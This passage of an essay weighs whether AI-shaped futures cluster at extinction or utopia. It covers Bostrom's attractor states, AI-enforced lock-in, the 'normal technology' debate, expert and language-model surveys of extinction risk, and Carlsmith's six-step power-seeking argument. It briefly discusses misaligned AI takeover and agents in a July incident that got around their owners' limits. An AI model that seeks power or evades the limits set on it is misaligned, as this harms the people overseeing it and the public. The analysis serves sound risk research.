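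If that is right, someone who wants the long-term future to go well should focus almost entirely on preventing catastrophe. Bostrom calls this rule Maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule can go wrong. In their example, terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would be somewhat authoritarian and make the future 5% worse for as long as civilisation lasts. If survival without this government is worth 100, Maxipok recommends the government even though the expected value is 95 with it and 99 without it.

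### Where civilisations come to rest

The idea that outcomes gather at two extremes draws heavily on Bostrom's view of extinction as an attractor state, which species tend to enter and never leave. He thinks advanced technology could create a second attractor state, in which a civilisation is permanently safe from extinction.

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) compares four long-run paths: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau not far above today's technology, and "posthumanity", a level of technology or wealth that radically changes human life. Repeated collapse and a plateau both become less likely over longer periods. In each cycle of collapse and recovery, a civilisation has some chance of dying out or advancing beyond the cycle. Unless that chance shrinks quickly enough, the cycle is certain to end. A plateau might last longer, because a very stable government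 with strong surveillance could prevent change. A posthuman civilisation might also fall back, though the risk could shrink as it spread to other planets and used superintelligent planning.

This argument is about technology and leaves open how good life would be. A civilisation at technological maturity, having invented nearly everything that can be invented, might be a paradise or a prison. Bostrom himself counts a global tyranny as an existential disaster if it is horrible enough and nobody can ever overthrow it.

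He was also more cautious about value than some of the people he influenced. According to Forethought's paper, he wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and less useful if they vary continuously. He expected two categories because extinction is all or nothing, and because many fairly good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible path.

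### A model with invented numbers

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how permanent states can produce two peaks. Suppose the world starts out unsettled, and each year it has a 2% chance of permanent loss and a 1% chance of permanent security. Half of such worlds settle within 23 years. After 100 years, about 63% are lost, 32% are secure and 5% are still unsettled. In the long run the split is two to one, because loss is twice as likely as security each year.

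If there is also a 3% chance each year of a permanent oligarchy, in which a few families hold all the power and everyone else lives fairly comfortably, half of all worlds end up as oligarchies. Every world still reaches a permanent state, but the most common one is neither very good nor very bad.

The peaks also weaken if worlds can leave loss or security. Suppose "loss" means a dictatorship that people might overthrow, and each state has a 1% chance per year of breaking down and leaving the world unsettled again.

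| Version of the model | Loss | Oligarchy | Security | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two permanent states | 67% | – | 33% | 0% |
| A permanent oligarchy as well | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Loss and security both break down at 1% a year | 50% | – | 25% | 25% |
| Loss is permanent, security breaks down at 0.1% a year | 100% | – | 0% | 0% |

The table gives the chance of finding a world in each state after a very long time. In the third row, every world keeps moving between states and spends about half its history in loss. Over a million years, nearly all of these worlds would have about the same total value, so the outcomes would form only one peak. The last row also has one peak, at the bottom, which worlds take an average of 550 years to reach.

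Even the first row gives two peaks only if all secure worlds are about equally good. In the model, a civilisation is secure if nothing can end it, so a secure civilisation could still be dull or unjust.

### Could anything last that long?

Past regimes ended because rulers died, their successors wanted other things, or enemies invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that human-level AI could remove these causes of change. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how this could work. A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AI whose goal is to enforce it. It puts that AI in charge of robot police and soldiers, and stores copies in many places in case some are lost. It periodically reloads the original to check that the working AIs still have the same aims. MacAskill compares this to being able to ask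 the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

Copying protects aims very effectively against random damage. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, and at each check the majority corrects the rest. With five copies, the chance that most go wrong at once is about one in 100,000. With eleven, it is about one in two billion. But copying doesn't fix a flaw in the original, which every copy would share. The method also requires people to solve alignment first, at least well enough to give an AI a complicated goal that it keeps.

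Aims could last without a single world power. Two countries could give their military AIs the same treaty to enforce, provided each could verify the other's AIs. MacAskill also describes ways for aims to last without a written constitution. Given the technology, Stalin might have uploaded his mind and filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. A ruler could design new citizens to approve of the regime, and would then not need to watch them. People might also edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics.

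A regime that can make itself safe for ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods, each twice as long as the last, add up to more than a million years. With a 95% chance of surviving each period, the regime would have a 42% chance of surviving them all, and with a 99% chance, about 84%. So the idea depends on rulers making very few mistakes, especially early on, when they have the least practice.

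One objection is that almost nothing in history has lasted, so the effects of today's choices should eventually fade too. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles, but this shows only that change can stop. He argues more convincingly that technology may be able to prevent some causes of past change, such as death and invasion. But new causes could replace them. Immortal rulers might quarrel, and Borretti's worry that an AI's values could drift over millions of years applies to any regime that lets its AIs keep learning. We also might not know whether a lasting change was an improvement. Immortality, for example, would surely shape the future, but it could keep kind people in power as easily as cruel ones.

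MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward term because a ruler may be able to change a society but never want to. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, under which a feature of society becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out falls sharply. He expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible values are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. In the model with two permanent states, the variance would fall by 95% in a century. He takes lock-in seriously but expects much more to remain undecided than the simple bimodal story implies.

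He even doubts that human extinction would leave this part of the universe permanently without civilisation. If other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation here. If no other species did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle the region. If those civilisations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less to the distant future than people usually suppose, though it would matter just as much to the people it saved.

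### Would lasting futures be extreme?

Lasting futures would gather at two extremes of value only if something besides their permanence pushed them towards the top or the bottom. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to expect such a push and reject all three, though they think the question is far from obvious.

Bostrom suggests that outcomes may gather at two extremes, much as a passing object is either captured by a planet's gravity or escapes it. A civilisation good enough to reach 1% of the possible value might go on to reach 90%. Wealth could help, because once people have everything they want for themselves, even a weak wish to do good might direct most of their spending. But their idea of the good could be wrong, and they might fill galaxies with temples to a favourite god. Some selfish wishes also have no limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount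 of wealth will satisfy them all. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments might be persuasive could also avoid hearing them.

Value might instead have a ceiling, as on the easygoing views, and most surviving civilisations might come close to it. But suffering does not seem to have a matching limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so there is no reason to expect bad futures to gather near zero.

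The remaining possibility is that the best use of resources is at least a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. A civilisation would then either devote itself to that use or achieve almost nothing by comparison. Some evidence suggests that experiences vary this much. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Forethought offers a thought experiment against this view, a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten years probably does not think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than those moments. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, partly because human imagination may be a poor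 guide to what other minds could feel.

Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, the outcome could fall between the extremes, because different groups may control different resources. If people who want the best use own 30% of the galaxies, the future gets about 30% of the possible value. This is a strong objection to the claim that outcomes gather at two extremes in a world of many powers, but a weaker one where a single ruler decides how to use everything. Whether the claim holds therefore depends partly on whether a lead in AI becomes lasting dominance. If it does, one person's values could decide the whole future, though those values might still be mediocre.

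Anyone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should also give some weight to outcomes in the middle. Suppose someone thinks Dichotomy has an even chance of being true, and that otherwise the value of the future is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. They should give about a 40% chance to a value between 10% and 90%.

### AI as a normal technology

Some people doubt that AI will push the world towards any final state soon, a view close to the replacement doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay on slow adoption published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) points out that they compare AI to electricity, the car and the internet, which changed nearly everything about daily life,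 but over decades and without ending in utopia or ruin.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better model changes little until someone turns it into a useful product and organisations learn to work with it. Laws may have to change too. These steps take time however fast the models improve, and benchmarks measure progress only in the models. They also distinguish capability from power. People are powerful mainly because of their tools, including AI. A very capable AI may have little power if its owners limit what it can access, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than keep AI in a few hands, which concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed if those few fail.

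Narayanan and Kapoor held to this view in 2026. Their *at a glance* lists a June essay on why AI has not replaced software engineers and will not, and an August essay that uses two case studies to argue that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, disagrees. He argues in *Import AI 458* (2026) that if AI advances as far as he expects, people cannot treat it as a normal technology.

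The evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR's finding that models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours is hard to reconcile with slow technical progress, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about adoption. In the wider economy, adoption still looks gradual, and US hourly pay was still rising. Inside AI companies, adoption has been extremely fast, judging by Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude now leads. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to use its own model, and its staff already know how the model works. The bimodal story begins with an intelligence explosion, which would need fast adoption only inside AI companies, where the argument from slow adoption is weakest.

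The July attack on Hugging Face is a reason not to be too confident that people can control AI agents, because the agents got around the limits their owners had set. But people noticed the attack, investigated it and tightened the limits, roughly as societies respond to accidents with other technologies. The forecast about software engineers is harder to judge, because firms may need fewer engineers long before they need none.

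Slower change also does not remove the final states. If both yearly chances in the two-state model fall to a tenth, 74% of worlds are still unsettled after a century, but the long-run split remains two to one. To change the split, people would have to use the extra time to make loss less likely or security more likely. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is mainly about what Narayanan and Kapoor call the medium-term future, so they could be right about the next few decades even if Bostrom is right about the next ten thousand years.

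Lovre expects powerful AI but still puts a lot of probability on outcomes between the two extremes. Weaker AIs would already have changed the world, probably making it more resilient, before anyone built a superintelligence able to disempower humanity. AI could also be superhuman at science without being superhuman at everything else. METR's failure to get useful new tests from its models gives this some support. But an uneven AI could still be dangerous if it is good at hacking.

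Lovre's most distinctive argument is that alignment may be fairly easy and still not lead to utopia. People who can make AI do what they want may not want anything very ambitious. As they do now, they would probably compromise with one another, and they would probably compromise with AIs as well. Lovre wants people to take the welfare of AIs much more seriously, partly because it would show future AIs that humans are willing to cooperate. Compromise is a good reason to expect a middling future as long as each side has something the others need or can make trouble for them. If people lose both kinds of bargaining power, as they might under gradual disempowerment, the compromise could end.

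### The same forecast on three scales

The same forecast can have two peaks on one scale and none on another. The table shows an invented forecast, with each outcome scored in three ways.

| Outcome | Chance | Do people survive? | Average welfare, out of 10 | Share of the best possible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | No | 0 | 0% |
| Harsh permanent dictatorship | 15% | Yes | 2 | 0.1% |
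| Comfortable dependence on a few owners | 25% | Yes | 5 | 1% |
| Free, prosperous world that stays near the Sun | 25% | Yes | 8 | 2% |
| Flourishing civilisation across many galaxies | 15% | Yes | 10 | 95% |

If only survival counts, the forecast is 20% bad and 80% good, with no middle because the scale has only two values. Measured by welfare, the same forecast is spread fairly evenly. Measured by share of the best possible future, it has two peaks again, with an 85% chance of a share of 2% or less and a 15% chance of a share of 95%. On this last scale, the free and prosperous world is at the bottom, almost level with extinction.

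Few people would group those two outcomes together, and the 2% depends on a particular way of measuring value. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* defines one future as twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better one and extinction in a few hundred years is as good as a guarantee of the worse one. Scoring the prosperous world at 2% therefore means being willing to swap it for a 2% chance of the galaxies and a 98% chance of extinction. Someone who would demand at least a 90% chance of the galaxies has to score the prosperous world at 90% or more, which moves it to the top peak. MacAskill and Assadi would refuse to give up a similar utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better, but that shows only that they value it at more than a thousandth of the best future.

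A broad definition of catastrophe can also leave few outcomes between the extremes. A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* argues that most kinds of lock-in that rule out the best futures would leave less than 10% of the possible value, and should therefore count as existential catastrophes. The commenter accepts exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that does not. On this view, a stable oligarchy might be a catastrophe even if the people living in it were comfortable.

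An average also doesn't show whether outcomes gather at two extremes. MacAskill's 10% for futures in which people survive could mean that nearly all of them score about 10%, or that there is a one in ten chance of a nearly perfect future and a nine in ten chance of one worth almost nothing.

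## What probabilities people have given

Most published probabilities are for extinction or disempowerment. Many come from AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting or deterring people with strong views about extinction.

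### What AI researchers answered

In response to one version of a question, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no deadline. Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large numbers. The researchers disagreed widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

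Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% even among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Worried researchers may have been keener to take part, which could have raised the mean, but this does not explain the median.

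The median researcher in the survey also gave roughly even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. But the median estimate was only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of outperforming them at every task, and a 60% chance within thirty years. So in 2023 the typical researcher took the idea of an explosion seriously but didn't expect the sudden jump that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument partly depends on.

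AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Globaia's *How It Could Go* reports that the median researcher's figure doubled between the two surveys, to 10%. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI also puts the median at about 10%, but describes it as the chance that AI "kills us all". The standard question also counts disempowerment that leaves people alive.

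The doubling doesn't necessarily mean that opinion changed much. AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways in 2023, and the answers to one of them already had a median of 10%, so a rise from 5% is meaningful only if both figures come from the same wording. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents near the middle change their answers.

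### Five grades of outcome

AI Impacts also asked researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity of AI that outperforms people at every task. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results for 2,704 responses:

| Long-run effect | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, with people soon flourishing far more than now | 23% | 10% |
| Good overall | 29% | 25% |
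| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad overall | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, for example extinction | 9% | 5% |

The average forecast has one peak, on outcomes that are good overall. The two extreme grades received an average of 32% between them, which limits how many researchers could have had strongly bimodal forecasts. At most 40% of researchers could have put a combined 80% or more on the extremes, and only if everyone else had put nothing there, so the real share was probably much lower.

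The grades are crude, though. Researchers who all chose "extremely good" might have had different futures in mind, such as a prosperous Earth or a flourishing civilisation across many galaxies, which MacAskill would score very differently.

The mean for "extremely bad" is also oddly low. That outcome should include nearly everything in the question about extinction and disempowerment, which had a mean of 16.2%, and its question assumes that very capable AI has already arrived. If the group's answers were consistent, its mean would be at least as high. Perhaps people give a disaster less probability when they also have to assign probabilities to four other outcomes. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116.

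### Other groups and other questions

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees. The table compares these forecasts and survey answers with those of the researchers in 2023 and the language models that Kauk tested.

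| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% |
| 59 safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
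| 241 language models, November 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | 10% |

The tournament's experts gave a figure about eight times that of the superforecasters for the same outcome by the same date, so differences in definition cannot explain that gap. Such differences explain part of the gap between the tournament and the safety leaders, who were asked a question that included disempowerment and did not mention AI. One leader put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment. The rest of the gap may come largely from who attended the summit, since few people go to a summit on existential security unless they already think the danger is serious. The mean answer at the summit was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

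Who is asked can affect the estimate more than which question is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question to people attending an event at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and also to two more years of AI progress and the addition of the word "unimpeded" to the question.

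RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives a very different impression because it reports what researchers worry about most. Only 3% named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence, while 11% named malicious use and 7% named jobs. These answers are compatible with AI Impacts' results, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about losing their job.

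The deadline attached to a forecast also matters. Globaia converts the tournament forecasts into yearly risks of about 1 in 20,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 2,500 for the experts. For comparison, the accepted limit for the failure of one existing dam is 1 in 10,000. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Spread evenly over ten years, that is more than 1 in 100 a year, at least 25 times the tournament experts' rate. The risk is unlikely to be even, since in most extinction scenarios it is concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, but the conversion shows how much stronger Hubinger's claim is than a 10% chance with no deadline.

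A study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative also produced a figure of 10%. It used the Delphi method, in which experts see the group's answers and can revise their own. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts put a 10% chance on catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. But the study counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single very destructive hurricane can cause losses that large. The experts also named the centralisation of power through AI as a major harm.

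### What the language models answered

Kauk put AI Impacts' question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each available level of reasoning. The middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Longer reasoning hardly changed a model's estimate but raised the upper end of the range it gave.

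The narrow spread is weak evidence that 10% is right. Models learn from overlapping text, which probably includes the surveys, and 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. It is more reasonable to treat the results as a rough average of what people have written, altered by the companies' training, than as 241 independent opinions.

Kauk also asked for the most likely cause of such an outcome. In 88% of answers, the models chose loss of control over AI, and almost none chose malicious use. Human researchers worry more about malicious use, at least over the next ten years. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% named it as the main danger of the coming decade. Another 28.2% named structural effects such as concentrated power and economic upheaval, which also ranked ahead of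 misalignment.

### Alexander's forecasts

Unusually, Scott Alexander has published numbers for almost every family. His June 2026 list on Astral Codex Ten starts from a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity, assuming companies continue their present safety efforts. He would put it at 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encouraged.

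If those first AIs do not eliminate humanity, Alexander gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits human potential. The AIs might be partly misaligned or obey a regime with abhorrent values, or an engineered disease or nuclear war might strike before superintelligence arrives. The 30% applies only to the remaining 80% of futures, so it adds 24 percentage points to the 20% chance that the first AIs eliminate humanity, for a total of 44%.

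| Outcome | Alexander's figure | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|
| The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | 20% | 20% |
| Something else permanently curtails human potential | 30% of the remainder | 24% |
| AI creates an underclass that lasts more than a generation | 20% | 20% |
| The world in 2100 looks like utopia to its inhabitants | 40% | 40% |
| It looks like utopia to us as well | 20% | 20%, all within the 40% |

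Even without the last row, the shares add up to 104%, so some of these futures must overlap. An oligarchy might both create a lasting underclass and curtail human potential. An underclass might also last from 2045 to 2080 and then give way to abundance, and the same world would count as a utopia in 2100. The forecasts of elimination and curtailment have no deadline, so either could happen later even if people are very happy in 2100.

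Alexander's argument for the 40% chance of utopia begins by ruling out extinction, permanent dictatorship and a permanent underclass. If utopian futures overlap with none of these, the 44% for ruined futures and the 20% for a permanent underclass must fit into the remaining 60%, so they overlap by at least 4 percentage points. If the whole 20% lies inside the 44%, another 16% is left for futures that are neither ruined, nor divided by a lasting underclass, nor utopian. The published figures don't show how large the overlap is, so this last group could be anywhere from 0 to 16%.

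They also do not give the chance that one person or group will rule. The 24% includes the chance of a regime with abhorrent values, but Alexander thinks most successful coups would probably turn out fine, so it might not include a mild dictatorship.

Alexander also gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If such a pause removed all the danger, the 20% would fall to 12%. He leaves it at 20% because a pause is more likely in worlds that were already going well, and because it may only postpone the danger. He thinks his real estimates with and without a possible pause are a few points either side of 20%, and rounds both to 20%. An error of a few points in that first figure would also change the 44%.

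### Converting a conditional estimate

Torges's figure of 23% for rule by fewer than 25 people looks similar to Alexander's 20% for elimination, but it assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves alignment. To compare them, we need probabilities for those assumptions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives, and a 70% chance that alignment is solved if it does:

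0.23 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.129, or about 13%

The answer depends heavily on the two invented numbers. With a 50% chance of superintelligence and a 30% chance of solving alignment, the answer would be about 3%.

Greenblatt's estimate that extinction is about 25% likely after a takeover by misaligned AI needs a similar conversion. On the first set of assumptions, there is a 24% chance that superintelligence arrives and nobody has solved alignment. If this always led to a takeover, which is a pessimistic assumption, the overall chance of extinction by this route would be 6%. The whole forecast would then be:

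| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| No superintelligence this century | 20% |
| Aligned superintelligence, with fewer than 25 people in control | 13% |
| Aligned superintelligence, with no such group in control | 43% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI, followed by extinction | 6% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI, with some people surviving | 18% |

We can add these probabilities, unlike Alexander's, because no future belongs to more than one row. The 43% that the two estimates leave open includes techno-feudal societies, worlds of rival powers and very good futures, and neither Torges nor Greenblatt gives a way to divide it among them.

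### Divided people and bimodal forecasts

An average forecast of 50% utopia and 50% extinction can come from two very different groups. In one, half the members are certain of utopia and half are certain of extinction, so no individual forecast is bimodal and roughly half the members are completely wrong. In the other, every member has a bimodal forecast, with even odds on the two outcomes.

Surveys of extinction risk mostly show the first kind of split. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts, mostly from the Nordic countries, about the risk of AI causing extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050 (Omni, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*). Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Others thought it was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought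 people knew far too little to give a number. These answers don't show whether any of the professors expected a near-perfect world if the catastrophe did not happen.

The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 also fell into two clusters, a large one that answered around 20–29% and a smaller one that answered 50% or more. The survey did not record how they divided the remaining probability, so a leader who answered 25% could have put the other 75% on utopia or on a world much like today's.

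The individual estimates that newspapers often list have the same limitation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of the probability of "doom", from less than 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, with Buterin at 10% and Hinton at 10–20%. It notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more generally. Even if everyone had used the same definition, a single number would not show what they expected if doom were avoided.

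The five-grade question is much more useful here because it had each researcher give a probability for every grade of outcome. According to Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many researchers therefore thought both extremes were possible, but they may have put most of the probability on outcomes in between, so their forecasts were not necessarily bimodal.

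The Cybernews poll includes both shares of respondents and the probabilities they gave, which are easy to confuse. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% of respondents expected AI to have a good long-run effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat bad one and 9.7% an extremely bad one. These are shares of respondents, so the last figure does not mean that a typical researcher gives an extremely bad effect a 9.7% chance. In the same poll, more than 40% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, so many of them saw a serious chance of a catastrophe they did not expect to happen.

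Alexander's own forecast is only partly bimodal. He gives a combined 60% to elimination and a world that looks like utopia to its inhabitants, which leaves 40% for other futures, including the "tiny shoreline" of rule by oligarchs.

### Families with few estimates

| Family | Main estimates |
|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Several large surveys, a tournament and dozens of individual figures |
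| Rule by one power | Torges's conditional 23%, and Caplan's 5% for a lasting totalitarian world government |
| Techno-feudal | Alexander's 20% for an underclass that lasts more than a generation |
| Many powers | Almost none for a lasting balance; Critch's 50% is for a gradual handover to AI that ends in extinction |
| Very good future | Alexander's 40% and 20%, the researchers' mean of 23% for "extremely good", and the estimates attached to *Plan A* |

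The shortage of estimates does not mean that people consider the other families unlikely. More than half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was justified about AI increasing authoritarian control and about AI worsening inequality. But these answers cannot be converted into probabilities. Someone might be extremely concerned about a dictatorship they consider unlikely, because concern also depends on how bad an outcome would be and how long it would last.

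Extinction is also easier to define, because forecasters can agree on whether anyone is alive. They may disagree on how much power an owner needs before a society becomes feudal, or how long rivals must coexist before their balance counts as lasting. Torges could estimate a probability partly because he limited the group in power to 25 people and specified what they had to control. Nobody has defined the techno-feudal and multipolar scenarios this precisely in a large survey.

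People working on AI safety increasingly want more attention given to the risk that people will use AI to take over. In the February 2026 survey, 43 of the 59 leaders wanted more resources for preventing this, while on average the leaders leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. LeCun's estimate of the probability of doom is less than 0.01%, among the lowest on record, but he told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger".

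## Arguments for and against giving probabilities

People who publish probabilities of AI catastrophe often admit they have little confidence in them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of one kind of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, but added that his estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He gave numbers anyway because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" would be even less informative.

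### The case for rough numbers

The main argument for giving probabilities is that decisions already imply them. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it never states a number.

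*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to cite, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. Governments have a similar choice about AI, and doing nothing is one of the options. The paper also addresses an objection known as Pascal's mugging: if tiny chances of huge disasters count, anyone could block anything by describing a big enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works only if those probabilities deserve some trust, which critics dispute.

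Numbers are also less ambiguous than words, since one reader may take "a real possibility" to mean 10% and another 60%. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* compared written intelligence reports, which readers had to translate into probabilities, with a market in which people bet on events. The market's probabilities were on average 11 percentage points closer to what happened. Some of that gap may exist because the market forecast better rather than because it used numbers.

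Numbers make disagreements easier to see and work on. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Without numbers, both groups might have called the risk small but serious. Once they knew how far apart they were, they could look for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

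People can also revise a number in public. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. Carlsmith also revised his estimate, to above 10% by May 2022.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith got his original 5% by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened. His argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy.

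| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways nobody intended and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
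| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is sensitive to small changes. Raising the first five numbers to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double it. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

One objection is that splitting a scenario into many steps and multiplying their probabilities makes the final estimate too low, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step more than 90%, and ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%. A writer could therefore make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

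It is also hard to take full account of how much the estimates for later steps should change if the earlier ones happen. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster is 90% likely, and if it is easy, each is 10% likely. Before anything happens, each step looks 50% likely, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the second step becomes 82% likely. If the second also happens, the third becomes 89% likely. The correct probability that all three happen is therefore 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

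A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as someone building dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second step. Carlsmith accepts that his result is a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe and would add a percentage point or two. He also rewrote the argument with three steps and got almost the same answer, but this is a weak check because he already had the six-step version in mind.

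Vivid stories can instead push estimates too high. A detailed story about robots, a secret plan and a bioweapon can feel likely because it is easy to picture, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Carlsmith had this worry about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI. It makes sense to guard against both errors by breaking stories into steps and then looking for routes the steps leave out, but nobody knows which error is larger in the published estimates.

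### The case against using them in policy

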